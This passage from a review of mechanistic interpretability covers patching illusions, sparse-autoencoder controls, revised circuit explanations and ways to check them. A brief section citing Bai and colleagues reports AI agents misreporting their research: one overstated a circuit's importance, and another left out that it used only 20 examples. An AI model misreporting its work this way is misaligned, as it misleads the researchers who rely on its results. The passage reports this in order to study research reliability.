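| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

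A figure above 100% means that the model on average came to favour the wrong name. Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. These results come from sentences with new names and templates, so the search had not just memorised its training examples.

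The team then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in the MLP, with an even larger effect. This is their strongest control, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Removing its disconnected part left most of its effect intact. It also closely matched the direction that the Name Movers are most sensitive to, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything passed along at that position must go through, and checking the result in other ways.

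### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, say they do not think these directions are illusions. A network's activations vary in many ways that its later parts ignore, so even a direction that carries real information will usually overlap with disconnected ones. They consider this overlap part of the geometry of networks, which a good method should find.

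To show that the test is too strict, Wu and colleagues used a tiny network from the paper they were criticising. It turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. If the input is 1 and a researcher patches in h₃ from a run with input 5, the output is 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction and patched with the rest, the output was only 1.8, so the test seems to reject a good direction.

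That calculation depends on whether the direction is rescaled to length 1 after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened direction, but the formula for patching requires length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the direction passes, but so does the misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the good direction keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading one keeps 40%. Either way, the test fails to separate the two, so the objection is right about this network. The test fails there because the network has only one output, so every direction becomes the same one when its disconnected part is removed. GPT-2 small's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test can still be informative there.

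Wu and colleagues also criticise how Makelov and colleagues measured success. Patching the MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues often see figures around 85% in their own work, so they regard this as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can also exaggerate small effects. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference but changes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a job in GPT-2 small, so three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. GPT-2 small also starts with a large logit difference in this task, so removing half of it is a real change.

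Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another of the experiments. Makelov and colleagues had also found misleading directions that made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only mean "give the other prompt's answer". A search that can fit a single example this closely will probably succeed in many places, so its success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

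The two teams agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the sentences about Mary and John, they also found the signal in the residual stream, where 70% of answers matched their hypothesis, but hardly any in the MLP, where 4% did. Subspace patching can find real signals, but a change in the output doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the patched direction. Researchers can guard against this mistake by also patching the whole component and repeating the search with random weights.

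Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, treat the mistake as an unstated assumption that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. They want researchers to list such assumptions whenever they make causal claims. Two people checked 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to these assumptions. They saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so the papers may state some assumptions elsewhere. One person read ten papers more closely and found that six discussed their assumptions in part.

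### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Tests on random networks have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding the parts of a circuit explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the originals. Researchers call each number a feature and hope that it stands for one idea, such as legal language or a person's name. To label thousands of features, they have a language model read the texts that activate each one and write a description, which they score by how well it predicts where the feature will be active.

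Automatic interpretability scores can be high even if the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained transformers with sparse autoencoders for transformers with random weights, and found similar scores for both.

One possible reason is that the text itself has structure. A random transformer still receives real sentences, and its residual stream still carries information about which word is at each position. A sparse autoencoder could therefore produce a feature that is active almost only on the word "doctor", and a language model could describe that feature accurately. But the pattern would come from the text, much as the outline of the bird came from the photograph.

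This result mainly shows that the metric is weak. A high score means that a description fits a feature, not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. The sparse autoencoder may well have found more interesting features in the trained network, but a score based on how easily features can be described would not detect this. Researchers would need to compare what the features represent, or test whether changing them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way.

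Even a feature that comes from training may not be one of the model's natural parts. Lin and Liu describe a 2025 study in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Researchers have also begun to compare the autoencoders themselves with random substitutes, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

A random transformer is a less useful control for a complete circuit because it can't do the task. It doesn't prefer "Mary" to "John", so a circuit has no behaviour to reproduce. A fairer control keeps the trained model and randomises only the part of the explanation being tested. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they compared how well the Name Movers and an average head copy names. The large gap is good evidence that the Name Movers copy names, because most heads in the same model would have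 failed the test.

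## Case histories of circuit explanations that were later revised

Case histories show what happened when specialists re-examined explanations that other specialists had published, so they bear on experts more directly than most of the psychology experiments do. The main cases below are included only because someone revised them, so they can't show how often circuit explanations are wrong. They do show which parts of these explanations failed and why those parts had looked secure.

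### Group operations

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The ways of rearranging a row of objects form a group, with 6 members for three objects and 120 for five. Several teams have trained the same kind of small network to combine two rearrangements. The network receives arbitrary labels for rearrangements a and b and has to output the label for ab, the result of doing b and then a.

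*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) claimed that these networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents the members of a group as matrices (grids of numbers). For example, every rearrangement of three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. To score a candidate answer c, the network supposedly multiplies the matrix for ab by the one that reverses c, then adds up the diagonal entries of the result, a sum called the trace. If c is correct, the two matrices cancel out and the trace is 2. If c is wrong, the result is a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a 120-degree rotation, with a trace of −1, so the correct answer always scores highest.

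The evidence for the explanation was impressive. In a network trained on five objects, traces for just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. When the team removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the main matrix for ab, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 from random guessing. Replacing the neurons' activity with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%. The team reported the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups. A known algorithm for modular addition also turned out to be a special case of this one.

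Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. In their explanation, each neuron tests whether ab belongs to a particular coset, which here means a set such as "all the rearrangements that send the object in position 1 to position 3". With three objects, that set has two members.

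A neuron could do this for three objects as follows. It receives 1, 0 or −1 when rearrangement b moves the object in position 1 to position 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Likewise, it receives −1, 0 or 1 when rearrangement a moves the object in position 1, 2 or 3 to position 3. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when b moves the first object to the position from which a moves it to position 3. If the total is positive, the neuron fires and counts against every answer that sends the first object to position 3. It doesn't fire when the total is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed for those cases. Enough of these tests rule out every wrong answer without any matrix multiplication.

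The two explanations describe different computations but predict almost the same outputs. Suppose the right answer is 231, which sends the objects in positions 1, 2 and 3 to positions 2, 3 and 1. Under the coset explanation, the network scores each candidate by how many objects it sends to the same place as the right answer does.

| Candidate answer | Score from matrices (trace) | Score from cosets (objects sent to the same place) |
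|---|---|---|
| 231 (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| 132, 213 or 321 | 0 | 1 |
| 123 or 312 | −1 | 0 |

The coset score is always the trace plus one, so the close match between the outputs and the traces, which had looked like strong evidence for matrices, supported cosets equally well.

Stander and colleagues had evidence that distinguished the two explanations. Almost every neuron in their 228 networks responded nearly identically to all the rearrangements in the same coset, which the matrix explanation did not predict. They looked for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer and found none, apart from the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. The loss also fell when they made the neurons treat negative totals as positive. That is strange if neurons multiply matrices, but it makes sense if they test for cancellation, because each neuron can then respond to totals of either sign.

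But the coset explanation was not complete either. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams' observations about individual neurons were true of every network it examined. Its explanation combines the two. A matrix that rotates or reflects a triangle also rearranges its corners, and knowing which corner goes where is the same as knowing the coset. The networks learn a small set of vectors like these corners, with at least one neuron for each pair of vectors. This explains why the 2023 paper found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs 25 neurons and the rare one 100.

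Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, the original results were weak evidence for it.

They therefore used a harder test, the compact proof that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend. They turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 input pairs. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for most of the others. With the coset explanation, it guaranteed nothing for any network. A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, since the program may just be inefficient, but many of the networks that failed differed from the team's explanation in ways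 the team could identify. The team claims to understand only about half of the networks.

Both earlier papers used the word "completely" for what they had worked out. Their observations survived, and the title of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) suggests that theorists still take the role of representations seriously. The weakest claim was that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had said what the layer achieved and had evidence that its output mattered, but they hadn't worked out how the neurons did the multiplication. The illusion of explanatory depth can arise in the same way, when people know what something does and believe they also know how it does it.

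### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113 and said that they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm. On their account, the network places each number on a circle, so that a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It uses trigonometric identities such as

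cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

to turn the two positions into the position of the sum. It then gives each candidate c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number up 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

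A formula of this kind, fitted to the network's outputs, explained 95% of the variation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Readers could also check the mathematics, and the clock analogy was familiar, so the explanation had more in its favour than most circuit explanations.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found a different algorithm in very similar networks. They called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle, instead of adding their angles, and works out which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. On a clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, of 12 and 1, and of 5 and 8 all lie on the line through the centre that passes halfway between 12 and 1, and all three pairs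 add up to 13, which is 1 on the clock.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't tell these pairs apart even though their sums differ. The closer two numbers are to being opposite, the weaker the signal. The formulas for the scores are therefore

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

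The team tested both formulas on a network whose attention was fixed to draw equally on both numbers. With the network restricted to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as good support for it, although the network was doing something else. The network also made up for the Pizza formula's weakness by combining circles. It answered correctly on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

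At this point the original explanation still seemed correct for the original kind of network, which has ordinary attention. Small changes in a network's size or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks seemed to use both at once. This suggested that researchers can't assume similar networks use the same algorithm.

Later work revised that lesson too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that all the earlier explanations describe versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a different set of similar numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further and argued that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm.

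Their argument starts from what each neuron in the hidden layer receives, which is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed for that neuron. If φ and φ′ are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The inputs a and b enter only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the midpoint's coordinates. Neurons like this therefore receive what the Pizza needs, not the products of cosines that the Clock would supply. In hundreds of trained networks, with either ordinary or fixed attention, φ and φ′ were nearly always close. The team also downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and found the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

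That conclusion may also be revised, because the argument relies on an approximation to what the neurons receive, and the earlier team's measurements of the outputs did differ sharply between the two networks. Every revision so far has kept the claims that the networks place numbers on circles, use a handful of frequencies, and produce outputs in which waves reinforce one another at the right answer. The dispute is about how the networks combine the two numbers after placing them on circles and before producing the outputs. The explanation of the group networks also failed at this kind of step.

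Recent papers still repeat the original explanation, largely without qualification. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as having found "a smarter way" to add by rotating points on a circle. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) says that the algorithm for modular addition "has been fully reverse-engineered". The explanation may have persisted while the details changed because a clock is easy to remember and explain.

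*The Discrete-Log Clock* describes the opposite mistake. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use a messy algorithm because researchers analysed them with the mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition. For numbers that wrap around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴ (81 leaves a remainder of 4), so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network only has to add the exponents 2 and 4. Feeling that you don't understand a network can therefore mislead too, since researchers who find a network baffling may just be describing it badly.

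### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a model reads "vex plum ort vex". An attention head in an earlier layer marks each word with the word before it, so "plum" is marked "comes after vex". At the second "vex", the induction head attends to the word with that mark, "plum", and raises its score as the next word. The rule works for any words, including random ones that have never appeared together.

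In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. They then made the much broader proposal that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to do better on later parts. They measured it by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th.

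"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, when in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the heads also did more abstract things than copying, so a fuzzier version of the same mechanism could plausibly explain much more.

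"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and it uses "might" throughout. The name "induction head" doesn't convey this uncertainty. The Anthropic team chose it by analogy with inductive reasoning, a much broader ability than repeating a sequence. "In-context learning" also has two meanings. The team meant a falling loss over a long text, while most researchers mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as answering "cold" for "hot" after seeing several pairs of opposites.

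*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads as rival explanations of in-context learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector head's output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts for a task, then insert that average into prompts whose examples have scrambled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

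The heads that scored highest for induction were mostly not those that scored highest as function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% on each test did not overlap. But the two scores were correlated, and function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top induction heads is therefore likely to remove some heads that also encode the task.

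To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed learning from examples in the prompt about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads did a lot of harm, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, which helps explain why research on small models had pointed to induction heads.

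On the original measure, however, which compares the loss at two points in a text, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function vector heads in the models with at least 345 million parameters. The difference shrank as models grew. The revision therefore mainly affects the broader claim, which other researchers had come to accept, that induction heads are the key to learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function vector heads start out as induction heads during training and then change, and they speculate that induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn.

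The narrow claim about what induction heads do has held up very well. It fits nearly all the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found in 2026, in new searches that could have found something else. It is probably the best example of a circuit explanation confirmed by later tests, and it is much more modest than the claim that made induction heads famous. A researcher who finds an induction head in a new model can be fairly confident that it will continue a repeated random sequence, since that is how the field defines the term, but would still have to test whether it does anything important for the task at hand.

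### Where a model stores facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where a language model stores facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to its representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. Restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the subject's name had an especially large effect.

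"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used its evidence that facts are stored in the middle layers to develop a way of editing them. The method changed the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to rephrased prompts. The successful edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

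The tracing and editing results confirm each other only if editing works better where tracing points than elsewhere. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at many different layers and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. For the standard kind of edit, the tracing results did not help in choosing a layer, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, tracing results and editing success were related, but knowing which layer had been edited was still a far better predictor of success.

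An edit in a middle layer can override a fact without replacing the original record of it, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. In the same way, closing any of several valves along a pipe can stop water from reaching a tap, wherever the water comes from.

Both original findings still hold, since causal tracing does show which activations can restore an answer after this kind of scrambling, and the editing method does change what models output. But the inference from one to the other failed, and so did the idea that a successful edit proves where a fact is stored. Readers could easily have missed this gap because the original paper presents finding facts and then changing them as one continuous story. Stander and colleagues cite Hase's paper among the work showing that even the newest interpretability methods can mislead.

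*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports another limit to the scrambling technique. The paper studies an AI agent that browses websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that the page doesn't have. Scrambling the list of available actions changed a valid choice only when the list was the agent's sole source for it. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same item earlier and could recover it from its own history. So where the information appears to be located depends on what else is in the prompt.

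### Which explanations get published

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, presents case studies of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, diagrams that trace one output of a model back through the features that contributed to it. One graph shows how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas become active and lead to "Austin".

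"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It adds that the examples in the paper were successes, and that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Papers on circuits rarely report a success rate. At this one, ten good examples would represent about 40 attempts.

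Readers who remember the ten examples but forget that the method worked on only about a quarter of prompts will expect too much from it on the next prompt. They never see the graphs that made no sense, so nothing corrects their impression of how often the method works.

The figure also measures how often researchers find graphs satisfying, which doesn't determine how many of those graphs are accurate. Suppose half of all graphs capture the main mechanism and half are misleading. If researchers find 40% of the accurate graphs and 10% of the misleading ones satisfying, a quarter of all graphs will be satisfying, and 80% of those will be accurate. If the shares are 30% and 20%, a quarter will again be satisfying, but only 60% of those will be accurate. In both cases, the researchers would find every example they chose to publish satisfying.

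The Anthropic team tested many of their graphs by suppressing or activating features and checking whether the output changed as expected. When they replaced the features for Texas with ones for California, for example, the model answered "Sacramento". Tests like this should make the published examples much more accurate than if the team had relied on satisfaction alone. They don't show how the model handled the other three quarters of the prompts, which may differ in kind. Perhaps the model's computation is simpler on the prompts that produce a clear graph.

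Aghzal and colleagues say that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They studied a less constrained case, a web agent running on a 7-billion-parameter model, which invented page elements in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. The team amplified or weakened the attention heads and MLPs that seemed most responsible, but the best of many combinations corrected only 8.9% of the errors while breaking 2.4% of the valid actions. Adjusting the model's activations along a single direction corrected 85% of the errors while breaking 7% of the valid actions, but much of this effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The team calls the result a partial explanation. More papers like this one would give readers a better idea of how often circuit methods succeed.

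The case histories above have the reverse problem, since a search for revised explanations misses those that needed no revision. Trout's examples of Galen and Ptolemy have the same weakness. Revision is not a sign of bad work either, and a field with no published corrections would be more worrying. Physicists and biologists revise their explanations constantly. The corrections described here came mostly from other interpretability researchers, who often used the original team's set-up or trained networks. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

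Readers can't use these case histories to estimate how likely the next circuit explanation is to be wrong. A fair estimate would need a random sample of published explanations, including those nobody has questioned. Independent teams would rerun the original experiments for each, search for rival explanations, and record separately whether the measurements, the proposed roles of the components, and the claims about other models held up. Fifty explanations would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 50%.

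## Ways to check a circuit explanation, and the evidence that they work

Circuit papers nearly always report a test score, but they seldom state what has to be true for the score to support the explanation. Lin and Liu found no section on causal assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers. They also rated ten well-known papers in more detail and judged that none tested its causal claim in a way that could have refuted it, although three partly examined how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Five presented a score such as faithfulness as support for the causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two distinguished the score from the claim, and both were critiques of interpretability methods.

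These ratings are rough. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to illustrate their argument, and one person rated them. When two people rated the 30 papers from their abstracts, they agreed only 57% of the time about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The rating of Wang and colleagues' paper also looks harsh, because they ran a completeness test that counted against their circuit. But the main complaint is fair, because a faithfulness score measures what changed when researchers intervened, and readers also need a reason to think that the change is evidence for the proposed mechanism rather than another one.

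Researchers have proposed many safeguards. No trials seem to have compared interpretability teams that use a safeguard with teams that don't, so the evidence for each one is mostly the mistakes it has caught.

### Claims that can turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition. One of their examples is the bell curve. In one dimension, most points lie near the centre, but in high dimensions most lie in a thin shell far from it, which is not what people naturally picture. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's internal vectors, a random point from a standard bell-curve distribution is almost always between 25 and 30 units from the centre.

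They thought pictures made the problem worse because a striking graphic can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is faithful. This is Trout's worry applied to neural networks. They wanted researchers to state specific hypotheses, say what result would count against them, and test whether their methods help people. They cited two studies of whether saliency maps help people predict a model's behaviour. The maps did not help in one study and helped only slightly in the other.

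Circuit research does better by this standard. Lee and colleagues consider many causal claims about networks weakly to moderately falsifiable. They add that an intervention should have the same effect on similar inputs and leave unrelated behaviours unchanged, and that many current claims don't meet these requirements.

The claim "these heads matter for the task" is weak because almost any drop in performance would fit it. It is much stronger to predict that ablating the heads will cut the logit difference by at least a third on sentences about gifts and will barely change how well the model continues a list, since either prediction could turn out false.

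### Pass marks set before the analysis

A pass mark is the minimum score an explanation must reach, written down by the researcher before seeing the results. Without one, a researcher who finds a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and measured effects can then decide that 0.7 is good enough.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass marks for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann tested the explanation first on the network it described, then on four more networks that started from different random weights but had the same input and output weights.

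| What McCann measured | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the network's outputs and the algorithm's | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 (fail) | Three pass, one fails |
| Largest difference in weights after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 (pass) | 0.26 to 0.30 (all fail) |
| Correlation between predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 (pass) | 0.52 to 0.69 (all fail) |
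| Correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 (pass) | Same measurement as the row above |

As McCann points out, the three tests that the explanation passed on the original network provide almost no evidence for it. The explanation used the network's own weights, so the weights had to match, and its method of predicting effects was mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements. The explanation narrowly failed the first test, which was the only real one on that network. McCann reported this as a near miss instead of relaxing the pass mark.

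McCann credits the pass marks with three of the project's most useful results:

- Networks that start from different random weights seem to represent the same information in coordinates that are rotated relative to one another. McCann proposed this to explain the failures on the other networks, then found the same pattern in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters.
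- Attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates the effects of patches from gradients, can be badly wrong in a fully trained network. In three of five bracket networks, its predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects.
- No rotation that McCann could find would bring the weights of two networks close enough to pass.

This is one researcher's opinion of what helped, and there is no similar project without pass marks to compare it with. The second result also shows a loophole, because after attribution patching failed, McCann replaced it with the method that was guaranteed to agree with the measurements. McCann had good reasons and disclosed the change, but someone less careful could use a similar change to turn a failure into a pass. Pass marks protect against this only if the researcher also commits to a method of making predictions.

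A researcher can also test whether a pass mark would catch a bad explanation. McCann made a decoy by damaging the part of the network that outputs how deeply the brackets are nested. The decoy's error on the first measure was nearly a thousand times that of the real network. This is reassuring, although a subtler mistake would be harder to catch.

Mahale set the rules for the large test on GPT-2 small before running it and drafted an abstract for each of the two outcomes, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. In one result, the claims drawn from the circuits differed more often than the circuits' answers did, by 33 percentage points, well above the required 10. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both analyses because setting a threshold in advance doesn't correct a misleading measure.

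### Predictions, controls and rivals

Researchers can test an explanation's predictions on inputs they set aside before looking for the circuit. New names in the same sentence template are a weak test. It is better to change something that should not matter if the explanation is right, such as the topic or length of the text, or something that should, as Wang and colleagues did when they repeated "Mary". Researchers who also record how sure they are of each prediction get feedback that can correct overconfidence. In McCann's study, testing the explanation on networks that were not used to build it exposed failures that tests on the original network could not have revealed.

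Null controls have exposed problems with saliency maps, subspace patching and automatic labels. Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they know. InterpBench provides 86 small transformers with known circuits for this purpose, although a method that works on them may still fail on a large language model.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of ablating a circuit with the effect of ablating the same number of random components. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by AI agents. One agent claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses for questions it can't answer. Ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random components, which contradicted the agent's claim that the circuit was important.

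Researchers can check a circuit explanation by writing down the best competing explanation, finding an experiment for which the two predict different results, and running it. The corrections to explanations of how networks perform group operations and modular addition support this approach, because they came from people who proposed another algorithm and tested both.

A crude shortcut is often a good rival explanation. According to the advice on forming hypotheses in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, models don't necessarily learn elegant algorithms and often use a simple rule that gives the right answer. For example, a model adding two-digit numbers could add each column separately without carrying. This rule would give the right tens digit 55% of the time, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits add up to 9 or less. Finding parts of a network that add pairs of digits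 therefore does not show that the network also carries.

### Repeats and coverage

Repeating an analysis helps only if the researcher varies something that could change the result. Many papers repeat their experiments with different random seeds, but in Mahale's test the seed determined only which prompts the search used. Fixing the seed lowered the rate at which two analyses gave different claims by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the ablation method lowered it by 3 points and fixing the scoring method by 14. A circuit that stays the same across five such seeds has therefore passed an easy test. In McCann's work, by contrast, each seed produced a newly trained network.

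Mahale proposes a rule for regulators. The company lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis with each, and finds the share that produce the most common claim. The regulator accepts the claim only if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement it will tolerate. In Mahale's test the share was 41.1%, far below the 80% that the loosest standard requires.

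A researcher who can't do thousands of runs could sample the settings at random. If 45 of 50 sampled settings led to the same claim, the share among all settings would probably be between about 79% and 96%. These 50 runs would be much more informative than a single run.

Agreement between settings shows that a claim is stable, but the claim may still be false, because every setting on the list could share a flaw that produces the same wrong answer.

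A statement of coverage gives the number of prompts, components and behaviours that the researcher examined, and how many of them the explanation covers. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring one part of this with behavioural coverage:

coverage = share of inputs x for which |s(S, x)| ≥ τ

Here s(S, x) is how much the model's score on input x changes when a researcher intervenes on the components S, and τ is the smallest change that counts as meaningful. Coverage can distinguish effects that have the same average but are spread differently across inputs. Suppose that ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference by 1 on average. It might lower it by 1 on every prompt, or by 5 on a fifth of the prompts and not at all on the rest. With τ = 0.5, coverage is 100% in the first case and 20% in the second.

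Even a small omission can matter. In the study by Bai and colleagues, one of the AI agents reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on all the examples was 0.72, so using fewer examples made the result look worse, but readers couldn't have known that.

Anthropic gave a good example of disclosure when it stated that its attribution graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This probably makes careful readers less confident that the method will work on a new prompt, but nobody seems to have tested whether such statements affect readers.

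### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in a paper's abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what method supports it. In the main text, the researchers would list their assumptions, give a reason to believe each one, and either test it or describe what would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false.

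They apply this proposal to the circuit for Mary and John. They say the explanation depends on the assumptions that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on the first two, because the circuit failed the completeness test and the backup heads took over after an ablation. Under the proposal, Wang and colleagues would have had to explain what followed from this, for example by saying that the 26 heads are enough to do most of the task but may not be the only way the model does it.

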